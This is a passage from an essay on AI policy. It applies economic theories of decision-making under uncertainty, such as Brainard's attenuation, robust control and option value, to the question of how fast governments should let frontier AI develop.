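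Sack's justification, that the latest setting is the best understood, is also weaker for AI. Holding an interest rate at 4 percent for a second year keeps the instrument where it was, but adding another 6 units of capability produces models that nobody has studied. Amodei compares trying to solve alignment with the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If lessons transfer that badly from weaker models to much stronger ones, developers could keep to a familiar pace and still face unfamiliar risks.

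The remaining candidate for doing nothing is whatever happens under the current rules. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, in effect measures restraint from this setting, defining pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Whether the setting is predictable depends on the forecast. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world already limits the speed of AI development. For example, an AI agent that books travel has to fail in real conditions before its developers can correct it. They have to wait for the data, and customers may not want to be test subjects.

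Leaving the rules alone would keep AI development at a fairly familiar pace if that limit is strong, but would quickly lead to unfamiliar models if Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement. Doing nothing may therefore be the choice with the most variable results.

A policymaker could justify a reference point by showing that its effects are the best understood. In practice, people often choose one by deciding who should bear the burden of proof. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* describes a dispute between supporters of a precautionary principle, which would limit experimentation, and supporters of an innovation principle, which would allow development with as little regulation as possible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers whether international law requires precaution against an existential threat from AI. It notes that unsettled science could in theory justify precautionary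 regulation, but that opponents cite the same uncertainty as a reason not to regulate.

Serious moral arguments support both principles contrasted in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Carlsmith replies, in effect, that a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to demonstrate its product's safety in at least as much detail as a nuclear plant or an airline does. Brainard's formula cannot settle this disagreement because it includes how much an outcome varies but not who should have to justify it.

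### Assumptions that fit badly

Brainard's symmetric loss poorly describes a choice between delayed medicines and a possible catastrophe, though it may be reasonable for inflation a point above or below target. The model also has only one decision-maker, whereas AI development involves several companies and governments, and one developer's restraint may change what its rivals do.

Brainard's target is also fixed, whereas the pace of AI development that a society can safely absorb changes with its defenses against cyberattacks, its laws and the state of safety research. Leicht points out that legislating becomes difficult if a bill takes longer to pass than a new generation of models takes to arrive. The target would then have changed before the policy took effect.

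Small steps are most useful when the policymaker can reverse a bad one. A central bank that raises its rate too far can cut it at the next meeting, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) cannot recall the copies. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the scale of the technology never falls, so a regulator that finds it has allowed too much can only prevent further growth.

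The formula also needs an average effect and a variance, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can give meaningful values for AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from many similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. They argue that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither similar past cases nor known rules to work from, so their estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Even the direction of a policy's effect may be unclear.

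They also think compromise is unlikely to work. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market and create single points of failure. Making AI widely available would help people defend themselves against ordinary misuse, but might make a superintelligence impossible to control. This is model uncertainty, like the guest's doubt about the open window. A policy halfway between restricting AI and sharing it widely may leave society exposed to both dangers.

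### Arguments that do not need the formula

Most advocates of incremental progress have never relied on Brainard. Some safety researchers favor a conditional pause. Under one version, developers would continue until a model could complete 80 percent of the tasks involved in copying itself autonomously, with 80 percent reliability, and then stop until they could show that the associated danger would not arise. Supporters argue that pausing later lets researchers study more powerful models, and that clearer evidence of danger would win support for a longer pause.

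Under a conditional pause, development can run at full speed up to a threshold and then stop, so the policy is neither attenuation nor gradualism. Uncertainty about the danger affects where a regulator sets the threshold, and a cautious regulator would set it low enough to allow for errors in the tests.

Carlsmith comes closer to gradualism. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to meet them and proceed. He thinks the idea of a single pause in which researchers solve the safety problem once and for all is misleading. Regulators would keep weighing the benefits and drawbacks of the next stage, and might adjust the standards if unapproved projects were catching up.

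Carlsmith also estimates how much a delay must reduce the risk from misaligned AI to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects delay to meet this threshold easily for at least a few years. He therefore rejects the view that a pause is worthwhile however small the risk, and is wary of demands for something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes.

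This test compares only average risks. Uncertainty matters more in his argument for "building the brakes", meaning gaining the ability to slow down if stronger evidence shows it is necessary. Fist and Khan reach a similar conclusion from a more skeptical starting point.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, defends partial measures against the complaint that they are futile. A two-year delay is worth something even if ten years would be better. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force, however small, as unlimited, and to dismiss a delay because it cannot last forever or a regulation because it would not obstruct every dangerous project.

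Grace also argues that restraint is ordinary. Researchers organized a moratorium on some early genetic engineering and then agreed on guidelines for continuing. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. This ban shows that societies can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but also that doing so for too long can do harm.

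Narayanan and Kapoor would rather reduce the uncertainty than slow down because of it. They want governments to fund research on how criminals and other attackers use AI, to require reports of harmful incidents, and to protect whistleblowers. In Brainard's model, such information would permit a bolder policy.

They combine this with resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. Many of the measures they propose, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, would help whether AI turns out to be dangerous or ordinary. Others, such as encouraging openly released models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course, which is a gradualist policy for spreading AI instead of restricting it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary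 Government Intervention?* concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. If that continues, resilience may be a weak substitute for slowing down.

Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, highlights Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world. Matthew Barnett, a critic of AI pauses, uses the same period to argue against delay. Some people favor delay because AI will change the world irreversibly, and they value a 2 percent better chance of an excellent future far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett objects that all large changes are hard to reverse, and that a general rule of delaying them to keep options open would have held back the Industrial Revolution, along with much social and moral progress.

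One reply to Barnett is that the Industrial Revolution's good results do not prove that caution would have been wrong at the time. Another is that people in the eighteenth century probably could not have used a delay to learn anything that would have improved the outcome, though delay might have been worthwhile if they could have. The second reply answers Barnett only by giving up the general rule, since it makes the case for waiting depend on what people can learn in the meantime. AI researchers can experiment on current models, so their case for delay is stronger than the case for delaying the steam engine was, provided that what they learn still holds for more capable models.

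## When uncertainty calls for bolder action

Waiting to learn more does more harm if the problem grows in the meantime. The policymaker in Brainard's model avoids that harm because the unknown number multiplies the policymaker's action, so a smaller action makes the outcome more predictable. In other problems, a larger action makes the outcome more predictable because the unknown number multiplies whatever part of the problem the policymaker leaves alone.

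### A problem that may feed on itself

Persistence is the tendency of a deviation to continue without any new push. Inflation persists if, for example, workers respond to higher prices by demanding higher wages, and companies then raise prices again to cover those wages. A central bank that sees inflation above target often cannot tell whether it will fade or spread.

Suppose inflation is 6 points above target. The bank knows exactly how to remove r of those points this year, but doing so causes an employment loss of r squared. By next year, the remaining excess has changed by a factor of p, and the loss from inflation is the square of the result. If the bank knows that p is 1, it should remove 3 points, for a total loss of 18, with 9 from lower employment and 9 from inflation.

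Now let p be 0 or 2, with equal probability. The average is still 1, but the remaining inflation will either vanish or double. If the bank again removes 3 points, inflation next year will be on target or 6 points too high, and the average total loss is 27. Removing 4 points lowers this to 24, and removing 5 brings it back to 27. The bank should therefore do more than it would if it knew that p was 1.

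For any initial deviation D, the expected loss is

r² + P(D − r)²

where P is the average of p². It is lowest at

r = D·P / (1 + P).

P equals the square of p's average plus p's variance, so greater uncertainty about persistence raises P and makes the best response stronger. This uncertainty matters only when the bank has some reason to remove less than the whole deviation. If restraint had no drawbacks, the bank would remove all of it regardless.

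*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this exception to a 1979 paper by the economist Roger Craine, who used a single-variable model, and lists later confirmations in more complex models. In one of these, *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002), Söderström explains that a more aggressive response can reduce uncertainty about future inflation. He found that uncertainty about the other parameters in his model made the best response weaker, as Brainard's result would suggest.

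The exception still holds if the bank can act a second time. Suppose the bank sees next year whether the remaining inflation has vanished or doubled, and then removes some more. The only inflation that counts is what remains after that. If p were known to be 1, the bank would remove 2 points each year. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 2, it should remove 3 points in the first year, for an average loss of 18. A bank that does nothing in the first year has an even chance of facing inflation 12 points above target, and would then have to remove 6 points at once. Its average loss is 36. Waiting has no benefit in this example because the bank learns the true value of p whether or not it acts first.

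### Recursive self-improvement and a rival's lead

Recursive self-improvement resembles this problem. The counterpart of excess inflation is the gap between what frontier models can do and what their developers know how to control. If models help to build their successors, a gap that developers leave open this year may double by next year. If compute runs short or research yields diminishing returns, safety research may close it. By the same arithmetic, a government that cannot tell which will happen should impose more restraint, and sooner, than one that expects the gap to stay the same.

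However, the central bank in the example knew exactly what its restraint would achieve, and a government slowing AI would not. The table includes that uncertainty and gives the best amount of restraint for an initial gap of 6, where restraint's effect has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of s, assuming that the two unknowns are unrelated and the government acts once.

| What happens to the remaining gap | Effect of restraint known | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
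|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| It vanishes or doubles | 4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Uncertainty about persistence calls for more restraint in every column. But when s is 1, a government that is unsure about both persistence and its instrument's effect should still apply less restraint than one that knows both. The effects of the two kinds of uncertainty cancel out when s is about 0.7. The argument for early and forceful restraint is therefore much stronger for a government with a tested instrument than for one that has to improvise.

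The same arithmetic can favor speed if a rival's lead compounds. Suppose a country that gets ahead in AI can automate its research and pull further ahead. If nobody knows how quickly its lead would compound, its competitors have a reason to build faster and close the gap early. This is a more precise version of President Trump's objection that a slowdown would only benefit China.

Lasting harm from delay fits the model less well. A death a year before a cure arrives is permanent, but one year's deaths do not cause more deaths the next year. Such deaths make delay more harmful on average, perhaps much more, but the harm does not multiply by an unknown factor. Delay would compound if each slow year made the next one slower, for example because researchers and investors left the field and did not return.

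A government choosing between these readings would need to know which gap would grow faster if left alone. For the gap in control, it would have to compare how much a gain in capability speeds up further gains with how much it speeds up safety research, which AI models may also automate. Whether a rival's lead would keep growing depends on how much the rival relies on the leader's work. A rival that advances mainly by copying would have little left to copy once it got ahead, and if the leader slowed down, the rival would slow too. But a rival that could automate research with its own compute might keep extending its lead. If both gaps compound, one country can't close both by either speeding up or slowing down, which strengthens the AI Futures Project's case for an agreement with China.

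### Preparing for the worst case

All of these calculations use probabilities, which for AI may be little better than guesses. Robust control does without them. It comes from engineering, and the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed it for economic policy. The policymaker lists the models of the world that might be true, finds the largest expected loss that each policy could produce under any of them, and chooses the policy for which that loss is smallest. In symbols, the problem is

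min over policies ( max over models of L )

where L is the expected loss from a given policy under a given model.

The method seems natural for a puzzle that the mathematician Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker wakes up in a dense forest, one mile from a straight road, and has forgotten which way the road is. A hiker who walks out for a mile and then circles the starting point at that distance will reach the road within 7.28 miles. The best route always reaches it within 6.40 miles.

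Unlike the hiker, who knows every place the road could be, a policymaker has to decide which models to consider. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, explains that economists usually start with a benchmark model and add others that make similar predictions. They can limit the set to models that past data would not easily reject. The choice is still partly arbitrary, and a different set can lead to a different policy.

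Early studies mostly found that robust control called for stronger action. In *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* (Giannoni, 2002), a central bank wants to limit inflation, fluctuations in output and large swings in its interest rate. It does not know exactly how strongly spending responds to interest rates or how quickly companies adjust prices, so it considers every value within a 95 percent confidence interval for each. If it knew both, it would raise its interest rate by 2.2 points for each point of inflation. Under the robust rule, it raises the rate by 8.3 points, with the response to output held fixed. In the bank's worst case, shocks have unusually large effects on output and inflation, and a strong response limits those effects.

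The robust rule reduces the worst-case loss from 3.30 to 3.02, but if the original estimates were right, it increases the loss from 2.28 to 2.46. Both changes are modest, at about 8 percent. Someone who thinks the worst case is unlikely could reasonably choose not to use the rule.

Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, examined many possible errors in a two-equation model of the US economy. Most of their robust rules were also more aggressive. One raised the interest rate by 6.4 points for each point of inflation, compared with 1.5 under the Taylor rule, a well-known benchmark. They explain that central banks fare particularly badly when the economy is unstable if left alone and hardly responds to policy, so only a forceful policy has a chance of stabilizing it. Adding measurement errors to the data barely weakened the 6.4-point response, because noisy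 data did not much change which models were worst. But when they considered only a one-time shift in the model's coefficients, the response to inflation became weaker.

Onatski and Williams's *Modeling Model Uncertainty* (2003) later argued that much of this boldness came from overemphasizing very slow changes in the economy. A small model of short-run fluctuations measures these changes poorly, yet these changes can do enormous damage in the worst case. When Onatski and Williams considered only changes that take 6 to 32 quarters, the robust rules became less aggressive. The paper also gives an example in which a rule that could withstand large shocks failed disastrously after a small change in the model. A comparison of many economic models, summarized by SUERF, a European network for research on money and finance, also found that model uncertainty called for more caution when policymakers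 focus on fluctuations of particular lengths.

A central bank that mainly wants to smooth the business cycle can reasonably ignore slow changes. A government worried about AI cannot, because it most wants to prevent a lasting loss of control. But the government lacks decades of data to rule out implausible models, so its worst case may reflect little more than the range of models it chose to consider.

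### Why the worst case can favor doing nothing

Barlevy showed that preparing for the worst does not in itself make a policy bolder. He applied the worst-case criterion to Brainard's problem, which is easiest to follow in the cottage example.

The room needs 8 degrees of warming, and each notch on the heater adds between one and three degrees. The guest who minimizes the average squared miss chooses 3.2 notches. A guest who wants the least bad worst case chooses 4, which leaves the room at most 4 degrees too cold or too warm, whereas 3.2 notches could leave it 4.8 degrees too cold. Four is also the best setting when each notch is known to add two degrees, so the worst-case guest acts as boldly as one who faces no uncertainty. If each notch could add between one and five degrees and the best estimate were still two, the worst-case guest would choose only 2.7 notches.

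The advice changes abruptly if the heater might cool the room. As long as it warms the room on average, a guest who goes by the average still uses it a little. A guest who prepares for the worst leaves it off, because any other setting might make the room colder.

A tiny change in the guest's beliefs can cause this switch. Suppose the strongest possible effect is 4 degrees per notch. If the weakest possible effect is just above zero, the robust setting is almost 4 notches, but if it is just below zero, the robust setting is zero notches. The worst outcome is nearly the same either way, a miss of about 8 degrees. But if the heater actually adds 2 degrees per notch, a guest who chooses almost 4 notches is comfortable, while one who chooses zero spends the night at 11 degrees. Barlevy considers such jumps a weakness of the criterion.

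When persistence is uncertain, the worst-case criterion calls for bolder action. Suppose that between 30 and 90 percent of each disturbance carries over into the next period, and that the policymaker has to commit to a fixed rule. If the share were known to be 60 percent, the best rule would offset 60 percent of the previous disturbance. Barlevy's worst-case formula raises this to 71 percent, because mistakes last longer when persistence is high. But a policymaker who thinks 30 and 90 percent are equally likely and minimizes the average loss should offset 80 percent, which is bolder than the worst-case policy.

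For AI, much therefore depends on whether restraint could backfire. If a slowdown could increase the total danger through side effects like those on Carlsmith's list, a government that follows the worst-case rule may have to leave developers alone. If the government instead fears explosive progress that policy can barely influence, Onatski and Stock's reasoning supports forceful restraint. Two people who each consider only one of these possibilities can reach opposite conclusions while both claiming to prepare for the worst.

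It would help most to know how much of the work stopped in one place would continue elsewhere, and how carefully. If only part of it moved, and to developers with similar safeguards, a slowdown would be unlikely to increase the danger from AI itself. If most of it moved to secretive or careless developers, a slowdown could backfire, and a robust policy might require an international agreement before any restraint.

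Preparing for the worst can also mean accepting more danger. Barlevy gives a simplified version of Giannoni's problem in which a policymaker has two goals and does not know how much of one it must sacrifice to advance the other. In the worst case the sacrifice is large, so the robust policy does less to advance the second goal. By analogy, a government that feared losing decades of medical progress for a small gain in safety would restrain AI less. Its choice depends on how much safety a given delay adds.

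### When the instrument may run out

A third reason for bold action is that a policymaker may soon be unable to respond. Central banks face this problem when interest rates are close to zero, because they can't cut rates much further. The US Federal Reserve reached that point in December 2008. By 2015 it was deciding when to raise rates again. In *Risk Management for Monetary Policy Near the Zero Lower Bound*, Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015) at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago argued that uncertainty was a reason to wait. The best policy in their simulations delayed the first increase by two to three quarters.

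Suppose the interest rate that would keep the economy steady next year is equally likely to be 3 percent or minus 1 percent. If it turns out to be 3 percent, the central bank sets that rate and output stays on target. If it turns out to be minus 1 percent, the bank can go no lower than zero, and output falls short. Output is never above target to offset this shortfall, so average output is below target even though the bank could set the average rate of 1 percent.

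The possible shortfall affects the economy before it happens. Households and companies that expect weaker output and lower inflation next year spend less and raise prices less now, so the bank should keep rates lower to offset this. Evans and colleagues call this the expectations channel. They also describe a buffer stock channel. If output and inflation tend to persist, the bank can push both a little higher now, which makes hitting the limit later less likely and less severe.

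When interest rates are at zero, central banks can still use other tools, such as buying bonds on a large scale. The limit would pose no special danger if these tools worked as well as interest rates, but their effects are more uncertain. Evans and colleagues note that Brainard's analysis therefore recommends using them more cautiously. That caution is a reason to use interest rates more boldly while they still work. In the simulated policy, the bank must also be prepared to raise rates quickly as the danger of hitting the limit recedes.

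In AI, governments may lose the power to slow development. A government might be able to restrain a few companies that need enormous data centers, but not thousands of groups that can train dangerous models cheaply. If it expects training to become that cheap, it should impose some restraint while it still can. It could also follow the Federal Reserve's example in reverse, and be ready to let development speed up as soon as it has a reliable way to slow it again.

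A country may instead lose the ability to catch up. Once it falls behind, it might find that no amount of money restores its position, whereas a country that is too far ahead can always slow down. In that case, moving faster is the safer choice. A government choosing between these arguments would have to find out which ability it would lose first, and whether it has a good substitute for it.

One such substitute is what Carlsmith calls building the brakes. Better verification of what companies are doing, and agreements that governments could activate quickly, would preserve the power to slow AI for longer. They would also weaken the argument for slowing it now, just as better tools for when interest rates reach zero would weaken the argument for keeping rates low. Advocates of pacing often want both, but on this reasoning, the more progress a government makes on the brakes, the less it needs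 to slow AI now.

### Caution and determination in the inflation of 2021 to 2023

Central bankers had to choose between these arguments soon after the pandemic. Inflation in Europe began to rise in early 2021, mainly because of supply bottlenecks. After Russia invaded Ukraine, food and energy prices surged, and by October 2022 inflation in the euro area had exceeded 10 percent, the highest in its history. Central banks often partly ignore a supply shock, or "see through" it, because raising interest rates doesn't produce more gas and reduces output further. That is sensible if the inflation will fade on its own, but harmful if rising prices lead to further price increases.

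Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank's Executive Board described two paths for central banks in *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility*, a speech at the Jackson Hole conference on August 27, 2022. On what she called the path of caution, they would treat monetary policy as the wrong response to supply shocks. On the path of determination, they would act forcefully even at the risk of lower growth and higher unemployment. Schnabel favored determination, and The Hill lists uncertainty about inflation as the first of her three reasons. According to Capital Economics, a research firm, she thought that high inflation might become entrenched and that doing too little was riskier than doing too much.

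Money and Banking's *Fed Monetary Policy in Crisis*, a blog post written during the inflation surge, similarly argued that US policymakers had failed to forecast the rise in inflation or appreciate how persistent it could be.

In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, a 2024 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen later estimated what determination would have required of the European Central Bank. They started from the forecasts of January 2023, in which the bank's policy rate peaked at 3.7 percent. A policy designed to withstand very persistent inflation would have raised rates sooner and to a peak up to 0.6 percentage points higher. The bank eventually raised its rate above the forecast peak by about half that amount.

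They found that wrongly assuming high persistence would do less harm than wrongly assuming low persistence. If the bank assumed high persistence and inflation proved less persistent, output would fluctuate somewhat more. If it assumed low persistence and was wrong, it would have to raise rates much more sharply later, which could harm borrowers and disrupt financial markets. They therefore advised against waiting to find out how persistent inflation was. They also cited Hakamada and Walsh (2024), who found that responding late worsens inflation, but that the bank can reduce the damage by acting more aggressively once it starts.

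The later course of inflation gives each side some support. Total inflation began to ease at the end of 2022 because energy prices fell, and European interest rates had little to do with that fall. Core inflation, which reflects underlying price pressures, peaked later and fell more slowly, as people worried about persistence had feared. The estimate by Brandao-Marques and colleagues starts after the bank had begun raising rates, so it does not measure the harm done by its hesitation in 2021. It also suggests that the right amount of extra tightening was fairly small, about a sixth of the planned peak.

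Central banks could partly make up for a late start because they had a tested instrument ready. A government that discovered late that AI progress was self-reinforcing might first have to pass a law, find a way to monitor compute and negotiate with other countries. Meanwhile, the gap would keep growing. The government would then have to use an untested instrument forcefully, although Brainard's formula favors using such an instrument cautiously. Testing a mild speed limit earlier would reduce the uncertainty about its effects, even if the government did not yet know whether it would need a strict one.

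## Irreversible steps and what can be learned before taking them

A government can repeal a mild speed limit that works badly, but developers cannot undo every step they take. When a step is irreversible and a better-informed decision may soon be possible, waiting has an option value that Brainard's model of a one-time decision does not include.

### What waiting is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers land that a government could either preserve or develop. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

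Suppose damming a valley brings a net gain of 2 this year. Next year, counting the loss of the valley, the dam will bring either a gain of 6 or a loss of 6, with equal probability. A survey under way will show which. The government cannot remove the dam after building it.

Building now is worth 2 on average, because next year's gain and loss cancel out. Waiting gives up this year's 2, but next year the government will build only if the survey is favorable. It then has an even chance of gaining 6 and otherwise loses nothing, so waiting is worth 3. An official who replaced next year's uncertain effect with its average of zero would see no reason to wait. The option value is the 3 that this official overlooks. In general it is

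E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where D and P are next year's values of the developed and the preserved valley, and E stands for an average. It is never negative, since choosing after the survey cannot be worse on average than choosing before it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a theory of business investment from the same idea. For example, a company can spend 100 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 10 this year, and next year its price will change permanently to either 15 or 5, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building today earns an average profit of 10. If the company waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen, for a profit of 65. An even chance of that profit in a year is worth about 30 today, so the company should wait even though building now is profitable on average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment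 Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that the two theories are formally equivalent. Neither theory depends on the decision-maker disliking risk.

The OECD, in a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that this argument requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. If the government canceled the survey, it would gain nothing by waiting and should build the dam at once. Similarly, a pause in AI development has option value only if people use it to learn something that could change what they do next.

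### Restraint can also be hard to undo

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) also applies the argument to protective measures. A government unsure about the harm from a pollutant may want lower emissions in case the damage is permanent. But it may also want to buy less pollution-control equipment, because it cannot resell the equipment if the pollutant proves harmless.

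The valley example can include both concerns. Suppose removing the dam next year would cost k, and building it a year late would add a cost of c. Each cost arises half the time, so building now is worth 5 − k/2 and waiting is worth 3 − c/2. Waiting is better only if k exceeds c by more than 4. (This holds while neither cost is above 6. Beyond that, the government would rather keep a bad dam than remove it, or give up a good one than build it late.) Waiting is therefore justified only when a step is much harder to reverse than the delay, not whenever the step is hard to reverse.

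For AI, k depends on what developers do with a new model. They can withdraw it fairly easily if they keep it on their own servers, but not once they publish its weights. Research ideas are also hard to take back once other laboratories know them. For AI, c includes research teams that break up, a lead that a country cannot regain, and rules that outlast their purpose, as the US ban on strep A vaccine trials may have done. A limit on the pace of development that expires unless lawmakers renew it would keep c low. A ban on building data centers would raise c, because a country that lifted the ban would need years to build them.

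Saphores and Carr studied both kinds of irreversibility for a pollutant that accumulates. They found no simple rule for when uncertainty is small, but when it is large enough, society should cut emissions immediately. Uncertainty about AI is large, but the sunk cost of restraint in their model is money spent on cleaner equipment, and a country that gave up a lead in AI could lose much more.

### Expecting to learn may justify more risk now

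The prospect of better evidence can justify either more caution or more risk today. Caution is right for the valley, where building now affects next year mainly by closing off a choice. But the prospect of learning can justify more risk when the decision is a matter of degree and today's exposure adds to tomorrow's. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a general condition for telling the two cases apart. Better information should reduce today's consumption of something risky only if that information makes an extra unit consumed today more harmful, on average, to later welfare. In many problems this condition is hard to check.

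*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines how the prospect of learning more affects current consumption of a substance whose harm depends on how much society has used in total, as with carbon dioxide. It compares two societies that face the same danger, only one of which will get better scientific estimates of the harm before the second period. Members of that society can expect to make a better decision later, so they will be better off on average, which is a reason to consume more now. But how well off they will be also varies more, because it depends on what the scientists report, and that is a reason to consume less now.

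When risks are small, or when the harm has only two possible sizes, the second effect is stronger only if

P ≥ 2A

where A is aversion to risk and P is prudence, the willingness to give something up now because the future is uncertain. In the utility functions economists use most often, this means that a measure called relative risk aversion must be below 1. A doubling of consumption must then add more to the welfare of a rich society than to that of a poor one. Estimates of this measure range from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of about 30. If it is exactly 1, as in many climate models, the prospect of learning makes no difference unless the damage is irreversible.

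In a simulation by Gollier and colleagues with relative risk aversion of 0.5, better information reduces the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4. If society also cannot remove the substance later, the best level is below 2. With relative risk aversion of 2, better information raises early consumption if society can remove the substance, but may raise or lower it if society cannot.

The claim that we will know much more in a year is not enough on its own to justify slowing AI. Someone who expects a reliable test for dangerous models next year could accept faster progress now because they expect developers to be able to stop in time. The claim supports slowing down if the test might arrive too late, or if developers could not by then undo what they had already done.

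### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a valley. It can learn by waiting if surveyors are studying the valley and will finish their work whether or not the dam is built. But if the government can find out how a dam affects the valley only by building and operating one, it has to learn by doing and would learn nothing by waiting.

Central banks learn about their instruments mostly by using them. Edward Prescott showed in 1972 that a policymaker who will decide again should therefore act somewhat more strongly at first than Brainard's formula implies. Suppose the guest stays in the cottage for two nights and wants 8 degrees of warming on each. Each notch on the heater adds either one degree or three, and the weather is so changeable that a night's temperature may not reveal which. Each notch the guest uses adds one-eighth to the chance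 of finding out. The best setting for the first night alone is still 3.2 notches, but it rises to 3.36 when the guest counts the value of the information on the second night.

That is a very small experiment. The first setting would reach the full 4 notches only if the guest stayed for five more nights and had no other chance to learn. Volker Wieland (2000) simulated a central bank's problem after German reunification, when the bank could not be sure how its policy would work in the merged economy. Inflation could stay too high for a long time if the bank ignored what it could learn from its decisions. Deliberate experimentation reduced this error, but it usually offset only part of the case for caution.

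People who want to release AI models to learn about them and people who want to wait often make different assumptions about where the information will come from. Economists have modeled both assumptions.

### Slow adoption when time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns whether a new technology is dangerous by waiting. Each sector of their economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger that eventually causes a disaster. A disaster would damage every sector that has switched, in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors could not switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the danger exists, no matter how many sectors use the technology.

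A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds

μ × λ × η × K

where μ is the current probability that the danger exists, λ is the yearly rate at which an existing danger causes the disaster, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and K is the present value of what it would then lose. In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, a danger that exists takes an average of 20 years to cause the disaster, half of the sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If nothing happens for 20 years, μ falls to about 8 percent.

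The best adoption path is slow at first and then accelerates. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years when it improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 percent. The faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly because the possible damage grows with its capability, and because a delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The model's formula implies that the first sectors should still adopt the faster technology sooner, after about 9 years rather than 18, but the last sectors should adopt it later. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

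Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they do not bear all of the damage. A uniform tax on its use can delay them, but the sectors where companies risk the least will still adopt it first, even if the damage to society would be greatest there. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using it until the risk has fallen.

Their result supports slowing the spread of AI more than slowing work at the frontier. In their model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so the model cannot show what slowing that improvement would achieve. Part of the early delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so that sectors lose little by waiting. The mathematics also requires the technology to improve more slowly than the rate at which society discounts the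 future (4 percent a year in the example), which rules out the explosive progress that worries Amodei.

### Faster adoption when only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that society discovers a harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods that count equally, and that a harmful technology also does damage of 4 in each. If nobody could learn anything, society should adopt the technology only when the chance μ that it is harmful is below 25 percent. Now suppose that full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and that society can abandon it if it is. The first period is worth 1 − 4μ on average and the second is worth 1 − μ. The total is 2 − 5μ,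 so adoption is worthwhile for any μ up to 40 percent. Between 25 and 40 percent, society accepts an expected loss in the first period in order to learn.

If society cannot abandon the technology, the same numbers imply more caution. Immediate full adoption is best only when μ is below about 14 percent. At 20 percent, society should adopt two-thirds of the way and wait for news before going further. Some adoption remains worthwhile until μ reaches about 29 percent, so the chance to learn can still justify limited adoption of a technology that looks slightly harmful on average.

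Gans compares this with Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls lab learning. The table shows how each kind of learning changes early adoption, relative to a society that cannot learn.

| How society learns | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower if the technology looks beneficial on average; otherwise faster or no change |
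| In the lab, as time passes | No change | Slower or no change |

Gans argues that laboratory tests are good at finding a product's direct effects but can miss what happens after people adapt to it. Generative AI might discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, and later help them by offering personal tutoring. A short trial could therefore lead a regulator to hold back a useful product. It could also make a social media algorithm look harmless when its wider effects on behavior are harmful.

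Gans mainly considers lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which are harms a society can recover and learn from. His model provides much less support for experiments that could end in catastrophe. With two periods, learning can at most double the acceptable chance of harm. If the damage were 400 instead of 4, learning would raise the acceptable chance from 0.25 percent to only about 0.5 percent.

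### Testing before release

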